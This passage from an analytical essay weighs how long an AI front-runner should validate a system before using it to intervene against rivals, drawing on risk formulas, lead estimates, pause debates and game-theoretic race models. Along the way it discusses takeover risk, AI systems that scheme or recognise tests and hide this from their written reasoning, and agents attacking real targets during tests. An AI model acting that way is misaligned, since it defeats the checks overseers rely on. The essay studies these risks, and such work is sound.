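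Evaluators can also underestimate what a system can do, and so how much harm it could cause if misaligned. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and AISI stressed that this result was only a lower bound on the model's ability.

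AISI believes it can greatly scale up its method of designing tests around past incidents. But it regards detecting failures that no earlier model has shown as an urgent open problem, and there are no past incidents on which to base tests for an intervention.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

If the front-runner cannot test the intervention, it may instead offer an argument that starts from the system's training and inner workings and concludes that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such an argument only gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability includes the case where it is not:

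P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | ¬A) · P(¬A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is flawed.

Suppose the front-runner's safety team claims a risk of one in a million. Reviewers think there is a 1 percent chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 5 percent if it does. The possible flaw alone adds a risk of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so the total risk is about 1 in 2,000, or 500 times the team's figure. If the team refined its argument until the claimed risk was one in a billion, the total risk would still be about 1 in 2,000.

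A 1 percent chance of a flaw is not an overly pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and authors do not retract every flawed paper. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though such errors can be fatal. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

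Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into those in the background theory, in the model that applies it to the case, and in the calculations. An asteroid forecast uses a theory of gravity that physicists have tested for centuries. The front-runner would need a theory of how training shapes an AI system's aims, and no comparable theory exists. Suppose the front-runner is still 95 percent confident in its theory, 96 percent confident in the model if the theory holds, and 99 percent confident in the calculations. Multiplying these gives about 90 percent, which leaves about a 10 percent chance of a flaw. If a flawed argument meant a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, the possible flaw would add about 5 percentage points to q.

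When an argument puts a risk close to zero, doubt about the argument raises the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. For ordinary estimates, Ord and colleagues accept that such doubt could just as well mean the true risk is lower than claimed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which deals with experiments such as those at particle colliders, mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. When the claimed probability is that small, practically all of the risk comes from the chance that somebody has made a mistake.

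The correction hardly changes larger risks. With the reviewers' figures of a 1 percent chance of a flaw and a 5 percent risk if there is one, a claimed risk of 8 percent becomes 7.97 percent. The problem therefore affects a front-runner that claims to meet a very strict limit much more than one that admits to a risk near the break-even point, unless the chance of a flaw is large.

A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, both will be flawed in only 1 in 10,000 cases, which would lower the risk in the example from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 170,000. But AI safety arguments easily share a weak point. An argument based on good behaviour in tests and one based on the system's written reasoning both fail if the system recognises the tests and doesn't mention this in its reasoning.

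### How much risk time removes

Estimates of r depend even more on judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the debate over AI risk with engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. The essay argues that risk managers routinely have to get imprecise and contested probabilities from expert opinion, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice.

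Greenblatt has estimated such probabilities for the plans he ranks by political will. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled increase in AI capabilities. Plan B has a lead of one to three years, and Plan C has two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a mostly uninterested company works with little computing power and almost no lead. In Plan E, hardly anybody makes a dedicated effort. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E.

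If the whole difference came from ten years of work at a steady rate, r would be about 2 percent a month. This probably overstates the effect of time, because Plan A also involves cooperation between governments and more resources. But the rate in the first months could be higher than the ten-year average.

The table compares this with the rates implied by McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year and by the values in Gan's paper on risk ceilings. The last two columns use the example's other starting values: q at 30 percent, λ at 5 percent a month and c at 40 percent.

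| Basis of the estimate | Implied r per month | Break-even risk q* | Months of validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, research before a superintelligence exists | 0.2% | 39% | 0 |
| Greenblatt, Plan A compared with Plan E | 2% | 29% | 2.3 |
| Gan, usual share of computing power for safety | 9% | 15% | 8.3 |
| Gan, all computing power for safety | 24% | 7% | 6.1 |

The highest rate is more than a hundred times the lowest. Much of the gap probably depends on whether researchers can study the finished system. McAleese was thinking of alignment research in 2022, years before that was possible, whereas Bostrom assumes rapid early progress once the system exists. A front-runner ready to intervene would already have the system, which is a reason to favour the higher rates, but nobody has yet observed safety research on such a system.

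All of these figures are judgements, and several come from people who share ideas. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions. He proposes a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until around 2040. His view fits well with Greenblatt's, but both use the name "Plan A" for their proposals, and agreement within one circle of researchers is weaker evidence than independent agreement.

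### Dividing the lead

So far, the front-runner in the example has used its whole lead for validation. In practice, it may need part of the lead to train a more capable system and part to carry out the intervention. With a known lead of eight months, all used for validation, it would act at a residual risk of 6 percent. If the intervention takes two months, only six remain for validation, and the front-runner has to begin at a residual risk of 9 percent.

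If the current system is too weak for the job and training a stronger one takes another two months, four months remain for validation. The stronger system may also start out more dangerous, because it is better at hiding its aims and its work is harder for humans to check. If its starting risk is 40 percent instead of 30, the front-runner will have to begin the intervention at a risk of 18 percent, double the previous figure.

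A front-runner can make this worse by hesitating. If it spends so long validating a modest system that the system no longer has time to complete the intervention, the front-runner will need a faster, more capable one. Training that system uses up more of the lead, which increases the pressure again. It may therefore be safer to settle early for a system that is only just good enough, but only if stronger systems are harder to align. That is uncertain, because if a system learns from fewer examples, its developers could prepare each one with more care.

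Human supervision also uses up the lead. If people check every step, a misaligned system has fewer opportunities to do harm, but the work can go only as fast as they can follow it. In a long intervention against fast-moving rivals, the front-runner might have to stop checking most of the work. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* sets out what would have to be true before people could defer to AI systems in this way, letting them do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions.

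The systems must not be scheming, meaning working covertly against their makers. They must do good work on questions where nobody can check the answer, such as how to align the next generation of systems. They must also have sound judgement where there is little feedback, and remain open to correction by humans. Systems that are good enough at the start could improve the alignment and judgement of their successors, so they need not be perfect. Redwood Research expects some such self-correcting process to exist but is unsure how hard it is to start.

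Redwood Research tentatively puts the chance that the AI systems manage the remaining risks after a good start at more than 90 percent, even with only about a month of lead. This figure leaves out most of what validation has to establish, because the post largely assumes that someone has separately dealt with scheming and with systems that behave differently in tests. If the front-runner is 80 percent sure of a good start and expects disaster otherwise, the chance of success falls from 90 to 72 percent, which makes the total risk 28 percent. Redwood Research also doubts that anyone will know at the time how much lead the AI systems need, so the front-runner would have to guess how much to leave them.

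### A floor under the residual risk

The example assumes that enough validation can bring q as close to zero as the front-runner wants. The evidence on testing and on flawed arguments makes this doubtful, and Greenblatt's estimate still leaves a 7 percent risk after ten years. Suppose validation can never bring the residual risk below a floor f of 5 percent. The floor could come from a 10 percent chance that the whole safety argument is flawed, with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if it is, or from a kind of failure that appears only in the real operation.

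Validation now lowers only the part of the risk above the floor:

q(t) = f + (q0 − f) · e^(−rt)

At a residual risk of q, another month removes about r(q − f). The expected cost of the month is still λ(c − q). Setting the two equal gives

q* = (λc + rf) / (r + λ)

With the starting values, q* is (0.02 + 0.01)/0.25, or 12 percent, compared with 8 percent with no floor. The formula is a weighted average of the rival's catastrophe risk, c, and the floor, f. Faster rivals move q* closer to c, and faster validation moves it closer to f.

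| Floor f | Break-even risk q* | Months of validation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 6.6 | 17% |
| 5% | 12% | 6.4 | 20% |
| 10% | 16% | 6.0 | 22% |
| 20% | 24% | 4.6 | 27% |

A floor of 5 percent on residual risk changes the best launch date by only about a week, so a team that does not know about the floor will still launch at close to the right time, after 6.6 months of validation. But the team and the board that approves the launch will believe that the residual risk is 8 percent when it is almost 12.

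A fixed limit below the floor causes a different problem. A front-runner that has promised to act only once q is below 3 percent will never act, and the total risk will rise towards the rival's 40 percent. That may be the right outcome for someone who rejects interventions on principle, but a team that sets the limit without considering a floor could end up there by accident.

A floor raises the break-even risk because, as with slow progress, another month of validation reduces the risk less. The intervention is no safer, and the total risk in the table also rises, from 17 percent with no floor to 27 percent with a floor of 20 percent.

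A laboratory that has neglected its testing methods can show, with correct arithmetic, that it should launch at 12 or 24 percent risk. It also supplies most of the evidence about r and f. A supervisor of the front-runner who checks only whether q has reached q* will let the worst-prepared laboratory launch at the highest risk. It makes more sense to ask for the total risk as well, and to compare it with the total that better methods could achieve.

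Better validation methods can be worth a long wait. Suppose the front-runner has reached a residual risk of 12 percent, and researchers are working on an independent check that would remove the 5 percent floor. Under the formula, the front-runner should act now, because another month of ordinary validation would no longer lower the total risk. But waiting for the new check would lower it, even with a rival that may deploy at any time, if the check is certain to work and will arrive within about six months.

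## Estimating the risk of waiting

The front-runner can test its own system, but the danger of waiting comes mostly from people whose work it cannot see. The running example reduces that danger to a rival hazard λ of 5 percent a month and a rival's catastrophe risk c of 40 percent. Before replacing these values with estimates, the front-runner has to decide which dangers to count. A danger counts toward the risk of waiting only if a successful intervention would end it. An asteroid is just as likely to strike next year whether the front-runner acts or waits, so it doesn't affect the decision about when to act.

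### The parts of the cost

| Danger during the wait | Would a successful intervention end it? | Place in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| A rival reaches the same capability | Yes | Part of λ, if the rival can and will deploy |
| A rival deploys something unsafe | Yes | λ times c |
| Somebody steals the model | Yes, if the thief has not yet used it | Adds to λ, with its own value of c |
| People misuse weaker systems | Only if it reaches copies already in circulation | An extra monthly hazard, for the part it ends |
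| War | Unclear, and it might start one | An extra hazard, or part of q |
| Deaths that a successful AI might prevent | Not by itself | Outside the total |

Theft can end a lead suddenly. A model's weights are the numbers that encode what it has learned, and a thief who has them needs only enough computers to run the model. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of theft each month, and that a thief would deploy the model at once, with a 70 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Then λ rises to 6 percent, the average c rises to 45 percent, and the break-even risk q* rises from 8 percent to about 10 percent. Validation may make theft more likely because it gives more people access to the system, but better security lowers λ and doesn't require any rival's consent.

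Weaker AI systems are already dangerous when people misuse them. In April 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an experiment in which one such model, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

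Shutting down rival laboratories would not remove those downloaded copies. Misuse that the intervention would end enters the formula in the same way as μ, the hazard of running the system during validation, so a 0.5 percent monthly chance of catastrophe from such misuse again raises q* from 8 percent to about 10 percent. If the intervention would end none of the misuse, q* stays at 8 percent, however great the danger.

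War is harder to classify because it could add to the risk of waiting or of acting. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that small wars can draw in great powers, and that AI makes this more dangerous by shortening the time leaders have to decide. It also suggests that a country at war may rush to deploy a badly aligned system, though it calls this the most speculative part of its analysis. If the paper is right, a war during the wait would raise both λ and c. But an attack on other countries' AI projects could start a war, and the front-runner has to include that possibility in q.

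Bostrom also counts the deaths that occur during the wait. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths. They are certain losses rather than a risk of catastrophe, and how much weight they deserve depends on whose lives and life-years count. An intervention that only stops rivals would not save these people unless it also made it possible to develop a safe AI that could.

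### How long leads last

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights.

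The gap looks different in cybersecurity, which may matter more for an intervention. In October 2026 Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. AISI found a gap of four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten in its earlier evaluations. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level with an American model from December 2025 in general ability and with one from February 2026 in cyber skills.

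Chinese laboratories progress faster by training their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates the American lead at 6.5 months and thinks it would be about 13 without distillation. Rivals can't distill a system that the leader keeps private, so the gap between released models may understate the leader's advantage. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap between released models could also grow to nine months because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

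Leads among all developers, including American ones, are much shorter. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The median is calculated per model, so a company also shortens it by overtaking its own earlier model.

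The relevant lead depends on who the front-runner is. A company has to worry about rival laboratories in its own country, so it should start its estimate from a lead closer to seven weeks. A government that can hold back every laboratory on its territory can start from its lead over other countries, which is several times longer. This is a strong reason for a company to involve its government, whether or not it has the right to act alone.

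### Turning a lead into a monthly rate

If the hazard is constant, the average wait for a rival is 1/λ, so λ is 1 divided by the average lead. An average lead of seven months gives

λ = 1/7 = 0.143, or about 14 percent a month

A median converts differently because half of the arrivals come before it. The rate is ln 2 divided by the median, so a median of seven weeks (1.6 months) gives a rate of 43 percent a month.

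The table treats each lead as the time until a rival deploys and leaves the other starting values unchanged.

| Basis | Lead | λ per month | Break-even risk q* | Months of validation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top place on Epoch's index | 7 weeks (median) | 43% | 27% | 0.5 | 30% |
| Open-weight behind closed models | 4 months | 25% | 22% | 1.5 | 28% |
| China behind the United States | 7 months | 14% | 17% | 2.9 | 25% |
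| The same without distillation | 13 months | 7.7% | 11% | 5.0 | 20% |
| The running example | 20 months | 5% | 8% | 6.6 | 17% |

All the measured leads are shorter than the example's 20 months. With a seven-week lead, waiting hardly helps, and the front-runner would accept almost the full 30 percent.

However, a constant hazard exaggerates the danger of the first few months. At 14 percent a month, a rival has a 44 percent chance of catching up within four months, which never happened in Epoch's comparison of the two countries. Suppose instead that the rival cannot catch up in the first four months and takes another three on average after that. The average lead is still seven months, but the best plan is now to validate for four months and act at a residual risk of 13 percent. The total risk is also 13 percent, about half of the 25 percent in the table. A front-runner with good grounds for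 believing in a minimum lead should therefore use all of it for validation before applying q*.

### Matching a benchmark and deploying a decisive system

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which took first place in a ranking of how well models build the visible part of websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six- to twelve-month lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

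On other tests, the same model was well behind. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it solved only about 39 percent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest leading models. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that it was about six months behind overall. He added that AI now progresses more in a month than it used to, so a shorter gap in time need not mean a smaller gap in ability.

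Developers can also make a model look stronger than it is by training it on tasks like those in public tests. Z.ai placed the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent.

A rival with an equally capable model may still be unable to do anything decisive with it, because it would also need enough computing power to run the model at scale, a plan, and some confidence that the model would carry the plan out. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The rival would also have to want to use its model this way. A company that sells chatbots might match the front-runner's system and never consider using it against anybody. But it could still cause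 a catastrophe by releasing that system as an ordinary product, so the front-runner must also count rivals that plan no intervention of their own.

If the rival needs seven months to match the system and another five to prepare to deploy it, the average wait becomes 12 months and the rate becomes 8.3 percent a month. If only 60 percent of rivals that get this far would deploy, the rate falls to 0.6 × 8.3, or 5 percent a month, the example's starting value. Multiplying by 60 percent is correct if new rivals keep arriving. If there is only one, the hazard starts at 5 percent and falls, because each month without a deployment makes it more likely that this rival is unwilling to deploy. The seven months are a measurement, but the whole reduction from 14 percent to 5 comes from the five months and the 60 percent, which are guesses.

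### How dangerous the rival's deployment would be

A fast rival may still take precautions, such as running its own tests, using safety techniques that the front-runner has published, or pausing when it sees the same warning signs.

The public evidence on rivals' caution mostly concerns misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but refused none of ten tasks that involved developing attacks on software. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* says that a voluntary White House review of powerful models reportedly does not yet cover open-weight ones. Weak safeguards against misuse suggest that a developer spends little on safety, but they do not show whether its next system would try to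 escape human control. Agents at American laboratories with stricter safeguards have attacked real targets during tests, so a front-runner should not assume that c is high for foreign rivals and low for domestic ones.

The front-runner can break c down into cases. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival validates its system seriously. Deployment would carry a 20 percent risk if it does and a 60 percent risk if it doesn't, so c is 40 percent. Now suppose the front-runner publishes its safety methods, which raises the chance of serious validation to 75 percent. That lowers c to 30 percent, q* to 6 percent and the total risk from 17 percent to 14 percent, even if the front-runner never learns whether the rival read the paper. Publication may also help the rival build a capable system sooner, but in this example it is worthwhile unless it raises λ above about 8 percent a month.

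### How decision-makers judge the time they have

The research institute RAND has run exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants advise the American president during an imagined crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, each with two turns and a simulated National Security Advisor leading the discussion. In the first turn, intelligence reports revealed that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asked for government support because its system had crossed a threshold that the company said amounted to AGI.

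Participants disagreed about how much time they had because they meant different things by AGI. Those who thought the first to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or obstructing China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

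The six discussions suggest that officials may not estimate λ first and then choose a policy, though so few discussions cannot show how a real government would behave. Participants' views on what AGI is and which danger is worse also shaped how urgent they thought the situation was. They also had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. A real front-runner would face the same problem with a rival's announced 12-month target, which may slip.

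People are likely to overestimate a rival, for several reasons. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that Americans mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for usable capabilities. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer, and they seemed to assume that a longer lead is always better. Anyone who assumes this will never think the lead is long enough to use some of it for safety. People also remember striking releases longer than the tests that follow them. Companies that want to move fast benefit when a rival seems threatening. Even sincere people can be wrong for years, like the scientists who feared a German atomic bomb.

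The case for expecting underestimates is just as concrete. Published comparisons include only models that outsiders can test, so they miss secret projects and systems that a company has not released. The policymakers who were comfortable with a lead of six to twelve months had little warning of Kimi K3. A front-runner may also watch the wrong competitor: Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns at the front. If ten of them each had a hazard of 1 percent a month, λ would be 10 percent, although none of them would look threatening on its own. (An estimate based on the gap with the best Chinese model already includes all of them, and adding their hazards again would count them twice.)

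In the example, overestimating and underestimating λ add about the same amount of risk. A front-runner that believes λ is 5 percent when it is 20 percent waits too long and adds about 5 percentage points to the total risk. One that believes λ is 20 percent when it is 5 percent acts after two months, when the residual risk is 20 percent, and also adds about 5 points. So the front-runner cannot use "better safe than sorry" to decide whether to round its estimate up or down.

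### When a pause adds risk of its own

The calculation assumes that during a month of waiting, the front-runner validates its system and everything else goes on as before. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could make matters worse. Most of them would change one of the calculation's inputs.

Several effects of trying to pause AI development would raise λ or make it harder to estimate. A push for a pause could draw attention to the technology's strategic importance and intensify the race. If governments agree to stop, some may cheat by moving their work into secret programmes, or they may accuse each other of cheating. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving during the pause, creating what AI researchers call an overhang, so development could jump ahead once the pause ended.

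Other effects would raise c. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. A pause with an exemption for national security could push work into the military, where there is less outside oversight and perhaps less skill at alignment. Validation could also suffer if bureaucratic compliance displaces real safety work, or if companies become defensive and sideline their safety researchers. Bostrom also fears harms not counted in the total risk, such as a permanent ban on superintelligence or an enforcement system that drifts towards totalitarianism.

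He does not conclude that pausing is a mistake, and he thinks even a failed campaign might bring more money for safety research. He is relatively favorable to the kind of pause in the example, in which a front-runner uses up its own lead. It needs no regulator, is unlikely to become permanent, and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But leads are short. He describes them as a small number of months, with no clear leader. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts the same limit for the United States as a whole. In a passage Qian quotes, Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

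A longer pause therefore needs other countries to take part. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres were idle. Inspections would make cheating harder, though they could miss small or hidden sites. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have backed some kind of slowdown, but neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026).

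Many of the objections to a pause also apply to using a powerful AI system to stop other projects. Acting against other countries' AI projects would draw far more attention to the technology's strategic importance than calling for a moratorium would. It would also drive surviving projects into hiding and require some system to prevent new ones. Someone who rejects a pause because it could end in totalitarian enforcement has to explain why a single developer with the power to shut down all its rivals would be less worrying.

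Whether an overhang cancels the benefit of a pause depends on whether the front-runner can keep validating its system during the pause. Suppose a six-month moratorium halves λ from 5 to 2.5 percent a month, and the overhang then raises it to 10 percent. If the front-runner can keep validating, its residual risk falls to 9 percent by the end of the moratorium. It should then act at once, and the total risk is 13 percent, compared with 17 percent without a moratorium. If the rules also stop validation, perhaps because they forbid running the system at all, the residual risk is still 30 percent when the moratorium ends, and the total risk is 25 percent. This is a reason for negotiators to exempt safety testing. But rivals have little reason to sign a moratorium if they expect the front-runner to intervene on the day it ends.

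## How competition pushes the accepted risk up

The break-even risk of 8 percent is the right threshold for someone who only wants to avoid a catastrophe, whoever causes it. A company or government in a race usually also wants to win, and it may dread a rival controlling the most powerful AI, even if that AI is safe. Both motives raise the risk it will accept.

Suppose the front-runner considers a rival's safe success half as bad as a catastrophe. In the running example, a rival that deploys first causes a catastrophe 40 percent of the time and succeeds safely 60 percent of the time. The front-runner will then plan as if the rival's catastrophe risk, c, were 40 + (60 / 2) = 70 percent, which raises the front-runner's own break-even risk to 14 percent.

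| How bad a rival's safe success seems, compared with a catastrophe | Break-even risk q* | Months of validation | Actual risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not bad at all | 8% | 6.6 | 17% |
| A quarter as bad | 11% | 5.0 | 17% |
| Half as bad | 14% | 3.8 | 19% |
| Equally bad | 20% | 2.0 | 22% |

A government that fears defeat as much as catastrophe acts after two months and adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk. Its rivals may reason the same way. If they respond by working twice as fast, the rival hazard λ doubles to 10 percent a month and the government's break-even risk rises to 33 percent. Its system's risk is already below that, at 30 percent, so the government acts at once.

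*Racing to the precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) analyses how teams' abilities, their enmity and their information about each other affect the precautions they take in such races. It doesn't explain why the teams invest in the race to begin with. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) calls this analysis the foundational framework.

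### Tan's preemption model

David Tan, a finance researcher, derives a more extreme result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, two states each decide whether to be the first to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is aligned and produces a prize worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each state D. The residual risk q is therefore 1 − π. The leader's and the follower's expected payoffs are

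L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because a misaligned system ruins the state that held back as thoroughly as the one that deployed it. When a state compares leading with following, the term cancels. Leading is better once the prize exceeds the preemption threshold

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

which doesn't contain D. Deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if L is above zero, which requires a prize larger than

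V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Suppose the follower in a race gets nothing, deploying lowers a state's payoff by 1, a catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 100, and the system has an 80 percent chance of being aligned. Then V_P is 1/0.8 = 1.25 and V_S is 21/0.8 = 26.25. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". With a prize of 20, the leader's expected payoff is 16 − 20 − 1 = −5 and the follower's is −20. Each state would rather lose 5 than 20, so it deploys, although both would be better off if neither did.

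A worse catastrophe does not weaken the incentive to lead. If D doubles to 200, the payoffs fall to −25 for leading and −40 for not leading, so leading is still better by 15. The preemption threshold stays at 1.25 while V_S rises to 51.25, so the suicide region grows. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive because a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive.

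He also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. Even if such a disaster convinced both states that their chance of success was 40 percent instead of 80, the preemption threshold would rise only to 2.5.

The same payoffs show how much risk each decision-maker would accept for a prize of 20.

| Decision-maker | Highest acceptable residual risk |
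|---|---|
| A state that expects its rival to deploy an equally risky system if it holds back | 95% |
| A state that expects nobody to deploy if it holds back | 16% |
| A planner who counts both states' gains and losses | 9% |
| A planner who also counts eight other countries that would lose as much | 2% |

Ignoring other people's losses raises the acceptable risk from 2 or 9 percent to 16 percent. Expecting the rival to deploy anyway raises it from 16 percent to 95 percent. In this example, a state's beliefs about its rival raise the acceptable risk far more than selfishness does.

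### Believing that one's own system is safer

So far the two systems have been equally dangerous. If a state thinks its own is safer, it has another reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium":

D(π_self − π_rival)

Since q is 1 − π_self and c is 1 − π_rival, the premium equals D(c − q), the expected harm a state prevents by deploying its own system in place of the rival's. With the running example's starting values and D = 100, the premium is 100 × (0.40 − 0.30) = 10. This is ten times the cost of deployment, so the front-runner would deploy first even if there were no prize.

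The best plan is still to validate for 6.6 months, because the premium comes from comparing deploying today with letting the rival deploy today. The rival is unlikely to deploy that soon. The premium justifies deploying immediately only when the rival is about to deploy or further validation would barely help.

It also depends on a developer believing that its own system is less risky than its rival's, and both sides can believe this at once. If two developers each put their own risk at 30 percent and the other's at 40, at least one of them is wrong. Tan finds this reasoning in how Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have justified their companies' part in the race. Because the premium grows with D, the developers who fear a catastrophe most may be in the greatest hurry if they also trust themselves more than their rivals. An outside assessment of both systems would be a better basis for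 such a decision than either company's opinion of itself.

### How far the model can be trusted

Two of the paper's formal statements contain slips. Proposition 2 says that the suicide region exists when

D > (πV(1 − 2S) − I) / (1 − π)

This condition contains the prize V, although the inequality it is supposed to come from, V_P < V_S, does not. Solving that inequality for D gives

D > SI / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

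for any S below one half. If the follower gets nothing, any positive D is enough. The published condition answers a different question: when S is zero, it shows whether a particular prize is too small to justify deployment. Proposition 3 has a reversed sign, since the width of the region is V_S − V_P and not V_P − V_S. Neither slip undermines the main result, and the corrected condition is easy to meet.

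The assumptions matter more. D cancels only because the rival is certain to deploy if the state holds back. If it would deploy with probability x, and the follower gets nothing, going first is better once the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − x)(1 − π)D) / π

With x at 100 percent this is 1.25, as before, and it rises to 3.75 at 90 percent, 13.75 at 50 percent and 25 at 5 percent. A front-runner facing the example's hazard of 5 percent a month therefore has little reason to rush in the coming month. Tan expects the pressure to ease if reliable monitoring shows that a rival won't be able to deploy for a long time. His result applies best to the end of a lead, when each side thinks the other could deploy any day.

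Monitoring could make that final period worse, because a state that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy its own unsafe system before it loses the chance. Tan calls this "breakout" instability and recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize.

The model also gives the second state almost nothing, because it assumes that the first AGI will bring lasting dominance. If the second state could expect 40 percent of the prize, the preemption threshold would rise from 1.25 to 6.25. It would reach the planner's threshold of 51.25 only if that share were about 49 percent. Modest promises to share the benefits would therefore raise the threshold only a little, and a state that expects to lose its independence may not believe even a generous promise.

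Tan's other remedy is to make developers post collateral that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. The collateral would have to be twice each state's loss from the catastrophe to match the planner's threshold. He admits nobody could post that much, though a smaller sum would still raise the threshold a little.

Finally, the model assumes that the two states are identical. According to Tan, the catastrophe term would still cancel with more competitors. But real competitors differ in their abilities, their safety work and how much they stand to lose, so a front-runner with a six-month lead faces a very different decision from a laggard about to lose everything.

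### Whether rivals could hold back together

Abraham and colleagues at RAND model two countries that choose simultaneously, before the race begins, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI receives A and the second receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a probability x, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss, written here as K.

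With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 25 percent, one country's expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to the baseline | 6 | 4 − K |
| Country accelerates | 8 − K | 6 − K |

If K is 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, since 7 beats 6 and 5 beats 3. Both countries accelerate and get 5 each, when they could have had 6. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If K is 4, a country whose rival keeps to the baseline does better to do the same, since 6 beats 4. Mutual restraint is then stable, because neither side gains by breaking it alone. The general condition for a prisoner's dilemma is

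(0.5 − x)(A − B) > K

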